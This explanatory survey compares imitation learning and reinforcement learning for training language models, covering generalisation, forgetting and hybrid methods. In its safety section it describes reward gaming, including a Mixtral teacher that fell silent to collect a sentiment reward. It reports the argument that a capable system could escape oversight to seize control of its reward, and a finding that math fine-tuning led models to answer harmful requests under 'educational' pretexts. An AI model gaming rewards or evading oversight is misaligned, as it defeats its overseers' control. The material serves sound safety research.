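If two answers out of eight are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the right ones get a weight of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. When each answer has a 0.1% chance of being right, all eight are wrong in 99% of groups. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, found that every run failed when they applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that rambled instead of answering. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand solved this by teaching the model the answer format. A stronger base model may not need this, as R1-Zero showed.

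Training by imitation is also usually more stable, because the demonstrations stay the same while the model changes. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player pushes boxes onto targets, reinforcement learning brought a Llama model to only 43% success on the kind of puzzle it had practised, while every version of supervised fine-tuning reached at least 91%. Verma describes a reinforcement learning run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. But supervised fine-tuning can also fail in ways that tests on the original task don't reveal. When Lin and colleagues renamed the controls in Sokoban, the fine-tuned models' success on the renamed version typically rose briefly during training and then fell to almost zero, even though they still did well on the original.

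Demonstrations can carry norms that nobody spelled out. An employee who never gives out a colleague's home address shows the rule without stating it. The evidence on how well models pick up such norms is mixed. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of safe reasoning. One set of examples raised the average safety score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.39 for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 but by only 0.02 for IBM's Granite, which started with a higher score. The examples also came from DeepSeek-R1, so they probably suited the first model better. Reinforcement learning with a safety reward gave more consistent gains. The study is only a partial test of whether models learn unstated norms, because developers do spell out that models should refuse harmful requests.

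Demonstrations can also weaken norms they don't cover. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned only on mathematical reasoning became more likely to answer harmful requests. The models' reasoning included justifications such as "for educational purposes".

### The safety argument and its critics

The argument that imitation is safer has two premises. One is that a system can game its reward, earning a high score in ways its designers didn't intend. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a sufficiently capable system would even have an incentive to escape oversight and take control of whatever determines its reward. The other premise is that training pushes a clone to do what its demonstrators would do, regardless of reward. If so, the clone's conduct should stay within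 the range of what people do. It may fail at a task, but it shouldn't succeed by means that would horrify its demonstrators. CeSIA says safety researchers favour imitation because it avoids such gaming, but adds that imitation isn't infallible.

A model that imitates people may also imitate the harm they do. Developers choose the demonstrators, and society has laws and audits for dealing with ordinary human misconduct, but these safeguards are less reassuring when a model makes far more decisions than a person. If demonstrators do something seriously harmful once in 100,000 decisions, a perfect clone that makes a million decisions a day at temperature 1 will do it about ten times a day.

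The argument also depends on how the clone behaves in unfamiliar situations, which the log loss doesn't constrain. Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness, because a reward that worked in familiar situations may be wrong in new ones. Still, a goal may carry over better than behaviour does. For example, the goal of arriving safely applies on any road, even though different roads require different steering.

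Another objection to imitation is that some useful work may be beyond what people can demonstrate. Clones sometimes outperform their demonstrators, but mostly by being more consistent and drawing on broader knowledge. AlphaGo needed search and self-play to go further. Some people would accept this limit, since a system that did competent professional work cheaply would already be valuable. Developers who want better performance often compromise by training a clone with rewards and penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour, as with InstructGPT and AlphaStar.

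### Keeping a reward-trained model close to a clone

This compromise maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ clone),

where π is the policy in training and β sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions cap the KL divergence instead. If the clone would follow some course of action with probability p, a policy that always follows it has a divergence of log(1/p). A cap of 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) therefore lets training turn a 1-in-22,000 event into a certainty. If the clone gives an action zero probability, no policy within the cap can take it.

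A reward-trained policy can stay close to an imperfect clone and still be far from the expert. Suppose a trusted employee never deletes a customer's files, but her clone does so 1% of the time. The clone's log loss is only 0.01 above the minimum, because KL(employee ‖ clone) = −log 0.99. A reward-trained policy that also deletes files 1% of the time has zero divergence from the clone but infinite divergence from the employee. Training on the log loss limits the employee's divergence from the clone, but it doesn't limit how far a policy close to the clone can diverge from the employee.

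Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result about an idealised clone that considers every computable hypothesis about its demonstrators and gives simpler ones more weight. Compare two hypotheses:

- People carry on behaving as they have so far.
- People carry on as before until some event E happens for the first time, and then do whatever maximises reward.

Until E happens, both hypotheses fit the data equally well. If the shortest program for the second is Δ bits longer than that for the first, the second keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. A reward-trained policy can wait for E and then switch to maximising reward, with a penalty of at most about Δ bits. For Δ = 20, that is about 14 nats. This holds however safely the demonstrators behaved. More data helps only by making simple new events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

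Cohen and colleagues tested part of this reasoning on Mixtral, an open-weight language model. They trained a copy to play a teacher in a written conversation, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The original Mixtral played the student and also served as the clone. When the teacher's divergence from the clone was capped at 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence occurred in the first few turns, because the original Mixtral also predicts more silences once a conversation contains several. With a cap of 10 nats, the teacher fell silent only some of the time.

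GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat version's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat version's 85% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who keeps responding with silence. If they are right, the policy moved more than 10 nats away from the people the clone imitates, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the clone.

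The experiment shows that training by reward can easily amplify a simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show. However, silence is far from catastrophic, and the idealised clone in the theorem cannot be built. The objection also applies less to a plain clone, which would rarely fall silent because it gives silence a low probability. The danger comes from training that finds such behaviours and makes them common.

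Cohen and colleagues propose a clone that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. With the remaining probability, the clone asks a person for help. If three plausible hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the clone never takes it. If one of the plausible hypotheses is correct, a policy close to this clone is at least as close to the demonstrator. The clone asks for help less often as it learns. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues accept that staying this close to human behaviour could limit a very capable system.

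### Other people's text and the model's own

For language models, the two methods differ in who writes the training text. For a question x and an answer y, supervised fine-tuning changes the parameters in the direction

E[∇ log π(y | x)], with y taken from the demonstrations,

while reinforcement learning changes them in the direction

E[A(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)], with y written by the model itself.

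The weight A can be calculated as in GRPO, and it replaces the +1 or −1 in AlphaGo's update.

Jiang and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning can be written in the second form, with a weight of 1/π(y | x) for an answer that matches the demonstration and zero for any other. A demonstration that the model would have produced one time in ten gets a weight of 10, and one it would have produced one time in a million gets a weight of a million. Unfamiliar wording therefore has the most influence on training. A method called DFT counteracts this by multiplying each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token, and Jiang and colleagues report that it improves generalisation. A likely drawback is that the model learns little from tokens to which it gives very low probability, and these may include the most important new facts.

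### Generalisation

In January 2025, Chu and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In the first, a card game, the model had to make 24 from the values of its cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model had to find its way through city streets. It learned to give compass directions, but the test required "left" and "right" instead. The prompt always stated the rules. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned 11-billion-parameter model and used equal amounts of computation.

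| Test with changed rules | Start | After more supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures above are for single steps. The pattern was the same when only the pictures changed. On routes in new cities, success rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 11.1% with supervised fine-tuning. But in the card game, reinforcement learning's gains with new rules were small and depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. The gain was 6 percentage points with ten checks and half a point with one. Reinforcement learning also couldn't fix a model that had already had too much supervised fine-tuning.

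Lin and colleagues traced much of the failure to the prompts. If "up" always means up during training, a model can reach a low loss without using the instructions. To check this, they told a fine-tuned model to answer in numbers but scored it as if the old words were still correct. It succeeded 93% of the time. They then gave the controls random names in each training example, and in some versions added reasoning traces. The table shows success rates in Sokoban for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

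| Training | Original puzzles | Controls renamed as numbers | Larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Moves only, varied names | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| Reasoning traces | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| Reasoning traces, varied names | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Brief fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Varying the names solved the problem with instructions, and reasoning traces helped with harder puzzles. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less convincing, because the reasoning traces came from a model that had been through reinforcement learning on the same task. Also, the reward in Sokoban was for matching an expert's move, so it could penalise an equally good alternative.

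Short training can also make supervised fine-tuning look worse than it is. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on about 20,000 mathematical traces. After one pass through the data, it was better at maths but had gained little in some other subjects and got worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming and from 44.1% to 63.3% in science, and it followed instructions better than the original. Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With the same number of training steps, the model scored 59.9% in science after eight passes through 2,500 examples, compared with 46.8% after one pass through 20,000. Training on lower-quality solutions made the model worse at programming and science. These comparisons are with the original model, so they show that supervised fine-tuning can generalise but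 not that it matches reinforcement learning.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) pointed out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning usually get different amounts of data. Their reinforcement learning used eight answers per maths problem, whereas supervised fine-tuning typically uses one correct answer. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on non-maths tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning came close to that score with about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had used, and matched it after the researchers added about 98,000 wrong ones. It did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the data came from the reward-trained model and 10% from a stronger model. The researchers think larger datasets helped because they included more of the rare solution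 methods.

As in Lin and colleagues' study, the best demonstrations depended on earlier reinforcement learning. The scores may also partly reflect answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the model fine-tuned on one answer per problem from the stronger model scored 1.1%, far below chance. It must often have failed to give an answer the grading program could read.

### Forgetting

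Training a model on a new task can damage its old abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both imitation and reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions and tool use, and a robot policy on picking up a can. They tried dozens of training settings for each method. At the same level of success on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less than those trained by imitation.

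Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far each method moves the model from its original policy. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time, solves it with a diagram 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. If it keeps only its successes, in the same proportions, it uses algebra 75% of the time and a diagram 25%. The new policy's KL divergence from the old one is −log 0.4 = 0.92, the smallest possible for a policy that always succeeds. If the model instead copies someone who always solves the problem with a diagram, it also always succeeds, but the divergence is −log 0.1 = 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the successful policy closest to the original.

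In a toy task of sorting handwritten digits into odd and even, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the language models. The KL divergence that best predicted forgetting averages over the original policy's choices, whereas the one in the theorem averages over the new policy's. Supervised fine-tuning also caused less forgetting when its data required less change to the policy. In the toy task, the researchers calculated the labels that required the smallest change, and training on those caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Training on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning gave about the same result as reinforcement learning itself.

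Later studies complicate this account. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised fine-tuning on answers from reinforcement learning reduced forgetting, but found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning also causes lasting losses, which replay reduces.

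The strongest challenge comes from *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (September 2026), which compared distillation students trained on their own text with students trained on text written by others. At equal learning rates (the size of each training step), students trained on their own text usually forgot slightly more. Lowering the learning rate prevented most of the forgetting without reducing success on the new task. This doesn't refute Shenfeld and colleagues, who varied the training settings for both methods. In distillation, both kinds of student are also trained to match the same teacher, whereas a demonstrator and a reward can lead a model to different policies. Together, the studies suggest that forgetting depends more on how far the target is from the original model, and how large the training steps are, than on who wrote the text.

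### Methods between the two

Some methods combine the simple objective of cloning with text that the model writes itself. In one, a checker filters the model's answers, much as DeepSeek filtered R1's, and the model trains on those that pass. Repeating this with fresh attempts is reinforcement learning with a weight of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. In tests on science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues found that models trained this way kept their old abilities about as well as models trained with GRPO, even though the method doesn't penalise wrong answers. Models trained with a method that penalised wrong answers but used text from other sources forgot about as much as those trained by supervised fine-tuning. Neither GRPO nor training on filtered answers teaches the model anything about problems it never solves.

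On-policy distillation gives more detailed feedback. The student writes an answer, and at every token a teacher model supplies the probabilities it would have given to each possible continuation. Training then reduces the difference between the two, for example

Σₜ KL(student(· | hₜ) ‖ teacher(· | hₜ)),

where hₜ is the question and what the student has written so far. As in DAgger, the student gets help in the situations its own mistakes create. According to Verma, the developers of Qwen reported reaching a leading maths score this way with about a tenth of the computation that reinforcement learning needed. The method can't use a teacher that supplies only text.

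The choice of loss can affect the student's performance more than whose text it learns from. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, students scored 71–73% on the new task when the divergence was averaged over the teacher's choices, as in the log loss. When it was averaged over the student's choices, as in the formula above, they scored 35–72%, depending largely on the learning rate.

The teacher doesn't have to be a larger model. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a method by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the teacher has a demonstration in its prompt and guides a student that doesn't. The student learns from the demonstration through its own attempts, without a reward, and forgets less.

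Another approach is to change the cloning so that later reinforcement learning works better. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, point out that a clone may omit actions that its demonstrator sometimes takes. If the demonstrator takes an action 10% of the time and the situation appears five times in the log, there is a 59% chance that the action never appears. A clone that copies the recorded frequencies then gives the action zero probability, so it never tries the action during reinforcement learning, even if the action would be useful.

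Their method takes account of how uncertain the data leave the demonstrator's behaviour. If every possible behaviour is equally plausible beforehand, an action that appears n_a times in n records, with m actions available, gets an average probability of

(n_a + 1) / (n + m).

If there are four possible actions and all five records show the same one, the clone gives that action a probability of 67% and each of the others 11%. After 500 such records, the probabilities are 99.4% and 0.2%. The clone therefore varies its actions where data are scarce and copies closely where they are plentiful. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that their policy covers the demonstrator's actions and that its guaranteed performance before reinforcement learning is no worse than an ordinary clone's. In simulated and real robot tasks, their policy also improved the results of later reinforcement learning.

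Cohen and colleagues recommend the opposite. In an unfamiliar situation, they rule actions out because the demonstrator might never take them, whereas Wagenmaker and colleagues keep actions available because the demonstrator might. Keeping them available makes sense for a robot arm that can safely drop a block a few times while it practises. When a single bad action could do serious harm, it is dangerous because reinforcement learning could make that action more likely.
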